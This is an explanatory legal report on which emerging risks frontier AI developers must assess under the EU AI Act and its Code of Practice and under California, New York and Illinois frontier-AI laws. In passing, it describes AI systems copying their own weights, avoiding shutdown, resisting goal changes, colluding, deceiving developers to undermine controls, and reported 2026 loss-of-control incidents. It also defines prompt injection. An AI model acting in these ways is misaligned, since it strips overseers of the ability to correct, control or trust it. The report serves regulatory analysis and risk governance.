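# Which emerging risks a frontier AI developer must consider in its risk assessments

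## What is an emerging risk, and which developers must look for one?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train or supply AI models at or near the most advanced level. In the European Union and California, the law requires them to assess the large-scale risks of those models. Some of these risks are well documented, but others are emerging, which means that they are either new or known but changing under new conditions, and that there is still little experience or data about them.

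Emerging risks cause problems from the start of an assessment, when a developer decides which risks to analyse. This step is called risk identification. If the developer leaves a risk off the list, nobody tests the model for it, sets a limit for it or builds a safeguard against it. The developer's report to the regulator can then be accurate and still omit a risk that later causes harm.

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act, in force since 2024, puts duties on the providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet them. The Code of Practice's Safety and Security chapter ("the Code" from here on) deals with large-scale risks. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the providers.

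### The steps of a risk assessment

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the Code and based its procedure on that definition. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that follows the Act closely, publishes the full text online as *Safety & Security Chapter*.

1. Identification. The developer lists the systemic risks of the model (the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models). For each one it writes risk scenarios, which are described courses of events by which the risk could turn into harm.
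2. Analysis. For each risk on the list, the developer gathers outside evidence, tests the model, works out the pathways to harm and estimates probability and severity.
3. Acceptance decision. The developer compares the result with its risk tiers, which are levels of risk usually set by a measurable capability. It adds a safety margin for error and future change, and decides whether the risk is acceptable.
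4. Mitigation. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer adds safeguards or holds the model back, and then goes through the steps again from identification.
5. Monitoring. Once the model is on the market, the developer collects information on how people use it and what goes wrong. The Code's drafters filed this under analysis, but it can only happen after release.

A signatory must complete the full round at least once before release, and again if its reasons for calling the risks acceptable no longer hold or the model's use changes materially. Between full rounds, it runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, for example whenever training passes a certain amount of computing power.

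A developer must estimate a risk even when data are limited. The Code allows the estimate to be given in numbers, such as a percentage range for probability and an amount in euros for damage, or in words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact. Estimates based on limited data are less reliable, which is part of the reason for the safety margin.

The later steps apply to "each identified systemic risk", so they skip any risk missing from the list. Two provisions can help catch an overlooked risk. Model evaluations have to include open-ended testing, which looks for unexpected behaviour without a fixed question in mind. Monitoring results, serious incidents and near misses (when a serious incident could have happened but did not) also feed into the next round of identification. Neither provision fully replaces a good list. Open-ended testing is part of analysing a risk the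 developer has already identified, so it will tend to stay close to that risk, and monitoring begins when people already have access to the model.

### Three cases under one name

The Code's glossary has no entry for "emerging risk". The term comes from general risk management. IRGC, a Swiss centre that studies risk governance, applies it to a new risk, or to a familiar one in a new or unfamiliar context. Such a risk looks potentially significant, but people do not understand it well enough to choose countermeasures with confidence. IRGC (2018) also points out that organisations may fail to notice emerging risks or neglect those they notice. It adds that many such risks fade without materialising, so a developer that takes them seriously will spend part of its effort on harms that never occur.

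For a duty to assess, it matters a good deal which of three situations the developer is in.

A known risk can grow as models become more capable. Hacking is older than AI, and every frontier developer lists cyberattacks as a risk, but the size of that risk changes with each generation of models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil-society groups, with researchers and members of the European Parliament, argue that the latest models acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities during 2026. The letter is advocacy for stricter enforcement, but an assessment from two years earlier could still have identified cyberattacks as a risk and badly misjudged its size.

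Researchers describe some other risks before anyone encounters them in practice. One example is a model copying its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to a computer outside its developer's control. Researchers have discussed this for years, and the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting it, but nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a case outside a test. Risks like this can quickly start to occur in practice. The same open letter refers to loss-of-control incidents in 2026 in which capable AI systems attacked European IT systems. Until then, such events had mostly been discussed in papers.

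There are also risks that nobody has described yet, and examples can be identified only in hindsight. When OpenAI opened its GPT-3 model to outside programmers in 2020, the field had no name for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that a model will read. The name dates from September 2022, when companies had already been building products on such models for two years.

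The law can directly require developers to assess growing risks and described risks, because evidence of them exists and a regulator can check a developer's list against it. A risk must count as described if anyone competent in the field has described it, even if the developer's own staff have not read the paper. (How far this standard of reasonable foreseeability extends is a separate question.) The law cannot sensibly require a company to list risks that nobody has thought of, but it can require the company to search for them. The Code does this through open-ended testing and monitoring, and through a recital on precaution in which signatories recognise that risk identification should take account of where adoption and research are heading. On this reading, a developer that never searched has failed in its duty even if no harm follows, but a competent search that finds nothing is enough.

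### Where the duty comes from

A frontier AI developer can owe the duty on four grounds, and they bind in different ways.

The strongest duty is statutory. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources" (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*). The duty covers risks from development and use as well as release, and it binds providers whether or not they have agreed to anything. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), it has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce it from 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The first formal requests for information followed on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI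 Office's first requests for information*. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic, among other things, how they had changed their risk assessments after recent safety incidents, according to a press report that Uuk summarises.

A code of practice binds only the developers that choose to sign it. A developer that signs takes on far more specific tasks than those in Article 55, and the code even specifies the kinds of evidence it should gather. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that a developer can withdraw its signature at any time. A developer that withdraws still has the same statutory duty.

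A developer's framework is its published policy on how it assesses and manages severe risks. On its own, the framework is a promise that the company can rewrite, but other rules can give it force. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework and exposes them to civil penalties if they do not follow it. A signatory of the Code must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it, and must check its own adherence at least every twelve months once a model is on the market. A company that names an additional emerging risk in its framework may therefore widen its legal exposure, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the document short.

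In a negligence case, a court considers after an injury whether a careful developer would have anticipated the harm and guarded against it, so the developer has no list of risks beforehand. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which counts software as a product, does not require proof of fault. Victims have to prove only a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Unlike the AI Act's systemic-risk rules, liability applies even to companies below every regulatory threshold. However, compensation comes only after the harm, and the damage from a catastrophe could exceed what the developer can pay.

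### Which developers the rules cover

The EU sorts models mainly by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in training. The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. Developers of these models have documentation and copyright duties. They must also assess systemic risk if a model has "high impact capabilities", which the law presumes under Article 51 when cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per token (a fragment of a word), so a model with 100 billion parameters would exceed this threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

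The threshold creates only a presumption that a model presents systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it may argue that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the arguments as too weak, the classification stands. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of its users. The provider of a designated model must wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

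The threshold did not change in 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act from that summer, did not amend these rules. The European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52*, both consolidated to 27 July 2026, show no amendments.

The 10^25 threshold may no longer be right. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute prints above the Code's text, the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting write that they assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic-risk duties. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the threshold within a few years, and they urged the Commission to raise it or add criteria based on capability. Their reasoning follows from the Act's definition, which ties systemic risk to the most advanced capabilities, because a fixed threshold falls further behind those capabilities over time. The open letter in Uuk's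 summary raises the opposite concern, that a developer could escape the most demanding obligations by under-reporting, since these depend on what providers declare about themselves. The letter calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute.

Companies that fine-tune or otherwise modify someone else's model become providers only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The rules can apply even to a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

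California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 operations, and it counts the compute used for later fine-tuning. The heavier duties, including the published framework, apply only to developers above that threshold whose annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeds $500 million. The AI Act has no revenue test, so a well-funded start-up with a very large model and few sales could have to do a full assessment under the Act but much less under California law.

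### The Code's legal status, and the developers that have not signed

The Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that it is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Article 55 lets a provider rely on such a code until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a formal technical standard written at the Commission's request.

Following a code does not prove compliance with the Act, even if the code is adequate. The Code's own objectives, in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, include the caveat that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". Compliance with a harmonised standard brings a legal presumption of conformity, as far as the standard covers the obligation, but Article 55 attaches no such presumption to a code. The French law firm UGGC Avocats writes in *AI Act* that adherence should give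 suppliers a presumption of compliance, which is more than the article grants. In principle, a signatory could carry out every measure in the Code, miss a systemic risk to which the available evidence pointed, and still be in breach of the Act. In practice, it faces less risk of enforcement, because the Commission has announced that for signatories it will focus enforcement on adherence to the Code.

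The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign, and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are also not on the list. The list does not reliably show which companies owe the systemic-risk duties, since companies without a systemic-risk model may also sign.

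A provider that does not sign the Code has to show "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the European Commission judges whether they suffice. The Commission says the provider must report the measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act, and it suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares those measures with the ones in the Code. Non-signatories may also face more requests for information, and for access to test their models, because the AI Office knows less about how they work. A company that rejected the Code may therefore still be measured against it. If its assessment leaves out one of the four risks that every signatory must cover (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation), a gap analysis will show the omission, and the company will have to justify it.

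## Which risks does EU law name, and which must the developer find for itself?

The articles of the AI Act define what makes a risk systemic, but they do not name any risk that a developer must assess. The Code names four for every signatory and sets a procedure that each signatory must follow to find others. A signatory must assess any emerging risk that falls under one of the four. For any other emerging risk, the signatory itself uses the procedure to decide whether it must be assessed.

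### The legal definition of systemic risk

Article 55(1) of the European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) covers "possible" systemic risks that "may stem from" a model, so a provider cannot wait until someone has shown that a risk is real. The provider must also look at the sources of each risk, meaning the features of the model and its surroundings that could give rise to it. The same paragraph requires adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and one stated purpose of this testing is to identify systemic risks.

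Article 3(65) defines systemic risk in one dense sentence, which contains four conditions:

1. The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models on record.
2. The risk has a significant impact on the EU market. The Act sets no minimum, either in euros or in people affected.
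3. This impact comes from the models' reach, or from harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm can be actual or "reasonably foreseeable", a phrase that needs a section of its own.
4. The risk can spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs from the developer through the companies that build products on its model to the people who use them.

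A very widely used model easily meets most of these conditions. Its reach alone can give it a significant market impact, for example if thousands of businesses rely on it and it fails for all of them at once.

Specificity is harder because it can be read in two ways. On a strict reading, a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities only if less advanced models do not pose it. On a looser reading, the most advanced capabilities need only make the risk substantially worse. Recital 110 supports the looser reading because it describes systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities and reach, and a risk that increases can already exist at a lower level. However, a recital can only guide the interpretation of an article, not override it.

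The strict reading also has the odd consequence that a risk can drop out of scope as it grows, because high-impact capabilities are always those of the current frontier. Suppose that only the best models can find serious flaws in software this year, and that free models can do the same next year. The danger will have grown, since more people can find and exploit the flaws, but it will no longer be specific to the frontier. Cyberattacks would stay on a signatory's list because the Code names them, but a risk that the developer has to find for itself could drop off.

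Recital 110 gives a long, explicitly incomplete list of examples, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, effects on democratic processes and the spread of illegal or false content. It also lists risks that international bodies had already singled out, including loss of control over models, easier access to weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, models that copy themselves, harmful bias, disinformation and loss of privacy. The Code's drafters made it compulsory to assess some of these risks and left the others to the developer.

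### The four risks that every signatory must assess

Measure 2.1 of the Code sets out two routes by which a risk reaches a developer's list. The shorter route consists of four "specified systemic risks". Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the final text that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, define them roughly as follows:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks: the model makes it much easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes the possible damage much greater. Accidents count as well as attacks.
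- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically.
- Harmful manipulation: the model makes it possible to distort what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do, through persuasion, deception or personalised messages.

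The filter does not apply to these four risks. A signatory cannot leave out CBRN risks on the grounds that its model is poor at biology. It must list them and test the model before it can conclude that the risk is low. The Code also requires the signatory to define risk tiers for judging the results on each of the four. For any other systemic risk, it may use different criteria if tiers do not suit the risk.

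The headings are broad enough to cover many emerging risks. Loss of control, for example, includes self-replication, deception, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and models that build or improve other models on their own. A signatory must write scenarios for each of the four risks, so it still has to consider what new forms those risks could take. If AI agents found a new way to avoid shutdown, the developer would have to treat it as loss of control even if the Code's drafters had not foreseen it.

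### The list that the developer compiles

The longer route begins with a list of candidates. The signatory considers which risks its model could pose to any of the five interests in the Act's definition: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The candidates are risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic", so at this stage a doubtful case belongs on the list. (A later section deals with the evidence that the developer must consult and the effort it must make.)

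An appendix to the Code gives examples under the five types. Several come from recital 110, such as major accidents and threats to democratic processes. Others go beyond the recital, including harm to public mental health, damage to the environment, harm to animals, and concentration of power. The appendix also mentions child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. Signatories "will draw upon" these examples, which is weaker than a promise to include them all. A signatory has to consider the examples, but it can exclude concentration of power, for instance, if it finds that its model could not contribute to it.

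The Code offers some relief for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment, but the developer can claim this relief only after identifying the new model's risks and finding no materially different scenario.

### How the developer narrows the list

The signatory then analyses the candidates and keeps those that are systemic. Samwald and colleagues divide the characteristics of systemic risk into essential and contributing ones. The three essential characteristics, taken from Article 3(65), are specificity to high-impact capabilities, significant market impact, and spread at scale across the value chain. The Code does not explicitly state that a risk must have all three, but this follows from the word "essential" and from the legal definition.

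Six contributing characteristics strengthen the case for keeping a risk:

- It depends on capability, so it grows as models improve or may appear only at the frontier.
- It depends on reach, so it grows as more people and businesses use the model.
- It develops quickly, and harm may arrive before anyone can put safeguards in place.
- It can cascade, setting off other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
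- It is difficult or impossible to reverse, like the public release of a dangerous model's weights.
- It is asymmetric, so a few people or events can cause disproportionate harm.

The Code does not weight these characteristics or set a pass mark. It also does not explain how dependence on capability, which is optional, differs from specificity, which is essential. Two competent developers could therefore start with the same candidate risks and end up with different lists.

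The signatory must also analyse where each risk comes from. The Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities, and 13 affordances and other circumstances, but none of these lists is exhaustive.

A capability is something that a model can do, such as planning over long periods, controlling machinery or recognising that someone is testing it.

A propensity is something a model tends to do. Two models may be equally able to deceive people but have different propensities, if one does so only on request and the other does so unprompted. The Code's examples include showing discriminatory bias, inventing facts, seeking power and colluding with other AI systems.

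An affordance is something a model's set-up allows it to do. A model in a chat window can only produce text, but the same model can spend money once a company gives it access to a bank account. The Code groups affordances with other circumstances that affect the risk, such as the number of users, the level of human oversight and how easily someone could remove the model's guardrails.

In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker praises these lists as the best of their kind. They are useful for emerging risks because a developer can combine their entries, which may reveal a risk that no list includes. For example, the developer could consider what might happen if a model that plans well and tends to collude gained access to thousands of other agents. However, an entry is only a starting point. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of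 Practice* (2025) notes that capabilities are not risks in themselves, and many of them are useful.

### Two illustrations

In one hypothetical case, users become emotionally dependent on a widely used frontier model. In another, a bank uses an ordinary model for credit scoring, and the scores are biased against some ethnic groups.

| Condition | Emotional dependence | Biased credit scoring |
|---|---|---|
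| Belongs to one of the five types | Passes (public health) | Passes (fundamental rights) |
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Arguable | Fails |
| Significant impact on the EU market | Passes | Probably fails |
| Can spread at scale across the value chain | Passes | Fails |

#### Illustration 1: emotional dependence

Suppose some users talk to a chatbot for hours every day and withdraw from friends and family. Public mental health is among the Code's examples, so the developer should put the risk on its list of candidates. If the model has hundreds of millions of users, even a small share is a large number of people. If other companies build companion apps on the model, a change in how it talks to people would affect all of those apps too.

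Specificity is arguable because people grew attached to much simpler chatbots, including ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned users' statements into questions. On the strict reading, this rules the risk out, but on the looser reading the developer has to find out whether its model's advanced capabilities make dependence substantially worse. This is plausible for a model that remembers months of conversation, speaks in a natural voice and responds to the user's mood. The developer could test it by giving the new model to one group of users and an older model to a similar group, and comparing how dependent each group becomes. Finding no difference would be a good reason to drop the risk, but dropping it would be hard to defend if the new model's users became much more dependent.

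The risk fits some of the contributing characteristics better than others. It grows with reach, and some of those affected may find it hard to recover, but dependence usually develops slowly and is unlikely to set off a chain reaction. Among the sources of the risk, the developer would probably want to consider the model's tendency to flatter users. The Code does not list flattery by name, but the developer can add it because the list of propensities is open.

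The filter no longer matters if someone exploits the dependence on a large scale. If the operator of a companion app used that dependence to steer the political views of millions of people, this would be harmful manipulation, which every signatory has to assess.

#### Illustration 2: biased credit scoring

The bank's model learned from past lending decisions and reproduces the prejudices in them. If the model does not meet the AI Act's criteria for systemic risk, its provider has no duty under Article 55.

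Biased credit scoring is a proper candidate for a frontier developer's list of its own model's risks, since non-discrimination is among the Code's examples, but it fails on specificity even on the looser reading. A simple statistical model trained on the same records would have the same bias. Biased scoring at one bank is also unlikely to affect the EU market significantly, and the bias stays inside that bank's system.

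The result could change if hundreds of lenders built their scoring tools on the same frontier model, because the bias would then spread along the value chain and could affect credit across the EU. The risk would arguably meet the specificity condition if the model could infer applicants' ethnicity from subtle clues that a weaker model would miss. In that case, the developer should either keep the risk on its list or have evidence that the model does not infer ethnicity this way.

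A risk that fails the filter can still cause serious harm, and other laws may apply to it. According to a legal commentary, *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an organisation such as a bank must assess the impact on fundamental rights before it uses a high-risk AI system to evaluate creditworthiness. This duty falls on the bank, not the model's developer. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, including this one, but the bank must still follow discrimination and data-protection law in the meantime.

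### What changed between the drafts

The compulsory list became shorter as the Code took shape.

| Version | Risks that every signatory had to assess |
|---|---|
| First draft | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; large-scale discrimination |
| Second draft | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of human oversight; large-scale harmful manipulation; large-scale illegal discrimination |
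| Final Code | Cyber offence; CBRN; loss of control; harmful manipulation |

Discrimination is the most important risk that the final Code dropped from those a developer must always assess. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gave as examples the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and the transfer of discriminatory patterns from one model to many products. That draft would always have required a frontier developer to assess the case of hundreds of lenders using one model, but the final Code requires this only if the risk passes the filter.

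In the second draft, the drafters also moved automated AI research, in which models develop better models, from its own entry into loss of oversight. It appears twice in the final Code, as a capability that can be a source of risk and as one possible cause of loss of control, so a signatory can hardly avoid considering it.

The drafters changed their minds more than once about all the other risks. The first draft allowed signatories to identify further systemic risks, and the second required them to consider a range of additional ones, including privacy infringements, infrastructure failures and excessive reliance on a few models. Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act objected that the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy entirely voluntary. As a compromise, the final Code requires every signatory to go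 through the identification procedure for all five types of risk, but the result depends on the signatory's own judgement.

Some of the changes made it easier for emerging risks to qualify. The drafters chose the risks in the second draft partly because major international reports already recognised them and because developers or scientists had shown that they could assess some aspects of them. The drafters encouraged signatories to use the same considerations when looking for further risks, but a new risk would rarely satisfy either. The final Code does not include these considerations among its essential or contributing characteristics, although the drafters did take international approaches into account when they chose the four specified risks.

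Other changes made the search for new risks less demanding. The first draft required developers to do significant exploratory work and to look beyond the risks they had already identified. The final Code keeps open-ended testing but makes it part of the analysis of each identified risk. The drafters also removed a recital under which gaps in the Code would not relieve providers of responsibility for systemic risks as they emerge. This probably changes little in law, because the duty under Article 55 remains.

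### The dispute over breadth

The Code's chairs and vice-chairs want the duty to be narrow. In the statement where they criticise the compute threshold, printed with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they also ask the Commission to make clear that the obligations apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They again cite the legal definition's link to the most advanced capabilities. A narrow duty would also let safety teams concentrate on dangers that only developers of the most advanced models can study.

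The request suggests that the matter was not settled in July 2025. It is also hard to reconcile with the Code the chairs had just finished. Under the Code, signatories are to draw on examples such as privacy and sexual abuse images, but much weaker models can already violate privacy and generate such images. If the strict reading were correct, signatories would add these risks to their lists only to remove them at the next step.

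The lawmakers who objected to the third draft argue for a much broader assessment. Once a model falls under the rules, they say, its provider must assess every systemic risk, including risks to fundamental rights and democracy. In their view, capability matters for deciding whether the rules cover a model, and the drafters confused that test with the question of which risks the provider must then assess. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess a broad set of risks once the Commission has designated them.

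Article 51 gives this argument some support, because the Commission can designate a model for its impact even if its capabilities are not at the frontier. If providers had to assess only risks unique to the frontier, the provider of such a model might have nothing to assess, and the designation would achieve little. But Article 3(65) counts against the lawmakers' reading, because it makes the link to high-impact capabilities part of the definition of systemic risk, and a provider cannot simply disregard that link once its model is covered.

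The looser reading of "specific" avoids the worst difficulties on both sides. It keeps the link to advanced capabilities, but does not exclude a risk just because weaker models pose a milder version of it. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question definitively.

Other critics are more concerned with priorities than with the legal definition. *EU AI Act*, a blog post about the first draft from the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face, criticises the taxonomy for discounting many of the more likely risks in favour of a narrow set that includes remote hazards. According to the post, this makes it harder to work together on evidence-based solutions to immediate problems. In one respect the criticism applies even more to the final Code, which no longer requires developers to assess the risk of discrimination. But cyberattacks and loss of control look much less remote after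 the incidents of 2026. Severity also matters, so an unlikely catastrophe can deserve as much attention as a common but lesser harm.

The EU has dealt with some present harms outside the Code. In the Digital Omnibus, it banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. This weakens the argument that a harm goes unaddressed unless the Code requires developers to assess it. The argument still applies to harms that no separate rule covers, and emerging risks will often be among them.

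The vagueness of the criteria may matter more in practice than which reading is chosen. "Specific", "significant" and "at scale" have no thresholds, and the developer applies them before any regulator does. A company that did not want to study emotional dependence could easily drop that risk by declaring it not specific enough.

The Code limits this freedom in some ways. When in doubt about its risk appendix, signatories agree to interpret it in good faith, considering the probability and severity of harm. They must also take account of relevant information from the AI Office when they list candidate risks, so the AI Office can alert them to a risk they have neglected. In a note to the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that "systemic risk" must mean the same for all providers, including those that do not sign, and that parts of the taxonomy might fit better in its own guidelines. The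 final Code requires signatories to follow any such guidance when they interpret the text. According to the European Commission, the AI Office also chairs a taskforce of signatories that aims to ensure they apply the Code consistently.

A signatory must describe to the AI Office how it identified systemic risks and justify its account of the ones it found. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice does not expressly require it to name the candidates it rejected or to explain each rejection. The report must make it possible to understand the results, and the AI Office could argue that the rejected candidates are relevant to that. Without them, the AI Office would struggle to tell whether a developer considered emotional dependence and had good reasons to reject it, or never considered it.

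## Which risks must be assessed under laws outside the EU?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law with a closed list of frontier model risks. Developers have no duty under these laws to assess a risk that is not listed, however serious it is. South Korea's law, by contrast, lists no risks.

### How California defines catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 after its bill number, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its assessment duties concern only "catastrophic risk". The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an online collection of AI laws, defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that meets three conditions:

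1. Contribution. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to the harm. The model does not have to be the only cause.
2. Size. More than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage and losses exceed $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident.
3. Conduct. In that incident, the model does at least one of the following:
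   - It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
   - Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
   - It evades the control of its developer or user.

A risk must meet all three conditions, though summaries of the law can obscure this. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists the casualty threshold alongside the kinds of conduct, as if any one of them were enough. Under the statute, a model that could escape its developer's control poses a catastrophic risk only if the escape could foreseeably lead to harm on that scale.

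The Act also excludes some risks that would otherwise qualify. A developer need not count information that people can already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). Reciting a published laboratory protocol is therefore probably excluded, but working out why someone's attempt to follow the protocol keeps failing looks much more like expert-level help. The other exclusions are lawful activity of the federal government and harm caused by a model in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

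The list of conduct covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If criminals direct a model step by step through an attack on a hospital network, they are arguably supervising it, so the attack would fall outside the list however much damage it did. Under the EU's Code, the same attack would be a standard example of cyber offence.

Accidents are another gap in the Act. Suppose a model that runs a chemical plant misreads a sensor and 60 people die. The model has not attacked anyone or evaded human control. A human operator who made the same mistake might be guilty of manslaughter, which the Act does not list alongside murder and assault. It is also unclear how a court would apply crimes that require intent to software.

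### What a developer must do about these risks

The framework that large developers must publish and follow has to cover ten topics. Several concern risk assessment, and for these the developer must describe how it:

- sets and applies thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk
- chooses safeguards on the basis of the results
- reviews its assessments before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
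- uses third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards
- assesses and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

Internal use is particularly relevant to emerging risks. A developer may use a new model for months before releasing it, for example to write code or help train the next model. If the model has a dangerous tendency that nobody has seen before, the developer's own staff may be the first people exposed to it.

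When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. These summaries are confidential, and the Act gives the Office no power to reject one or order a better assessment.

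The Office also receives reports of critical safety incidents, which the legislature's findings in SB 53 link to "ongoing and emerging risks". Most reportable incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. However, developers must also report a model that deceives them to undermine their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The state could therefore learn about a new kind of behaviour before anyone is hurt, but only if the behaviour relates to one of the listed risks.

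### Whether the assessment has to be good

SB 53 requires a developer to describe its method for assessing risks and then follow it, but the law does not set a standard of quality for the assessments. A developer that commits in its framework to having outside biologists test every model breaks the law if it skips those tests, while one that commits only to a short internal questionnaire can probably comply by filling it in.

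The Act sets some minimum requirements. A framework must cover internal use, because the Act lists that topic. It must also provide for at least some assessments, since the Act is written on the assumption that the developer has thresholds and applies them. The Act defines a framework as documented technical and organisational protocols, so a page of general principles is unlikely to be enough.

Developers must also avoid making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They have a defence only if the statement was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. A developer that publicly ruled out a risk without looking for evidence might struggle to show that this was reasonable. But this is mainly a duty of honesty, so a developer can meet it by honestly reporting a weak assessment.

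The Act refers to higher standards without imposing them. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice, but the Act does not specify which ones. It encourages developers to match best practice in their published disclosures but expressly does not require it. The legislature also says in its findings that safety will depend partly on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks, but this expresses a hope and carries no penalty.

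California chose this design deliberately. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the findings of SB 53 cite, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer and others, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies then check their claims. According to the Carnegie report, California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be. Requiring more detail would make superficial methods easier to spot, but would not by itself make them unlawful.

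A developer that faithfully follows its own method would probably comply with California's law even if the method misses a systemic risk, whereas a provider in the EU can still be in breach of Article 55.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment replaced the Act's whole text, which had covered harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes. The new version, published by the New York State Senate, uses California's definition word for word. This definition suits emerging risks better, because a developer can often foresee a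 harm without thinking it probable.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It uses the same definition, with the same thresholds, conduct and exclusions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers of frontier models will operate in all of them.

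| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Harm threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Same |
| Listed conduct | Weapons assistance; unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime; evading control | Same | Same |
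| Who receives summaries on internal use | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Official review | Yearly, of which models and developers the law covers | Yearly from 2028, of the whole law | Yearly from 2029, of the whole law |
| Can an agency add a new kind of risk? | No | Probably not | No |

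The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks required in California and New York as identical, but only New York's must describe the developer's methods "in detail". That small difference in wording could matter because it gives New York a better argument against a vague framework. New York and Illinois give their agencies a say in how often a developer reports on internal use. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit of whether large developers have complied.

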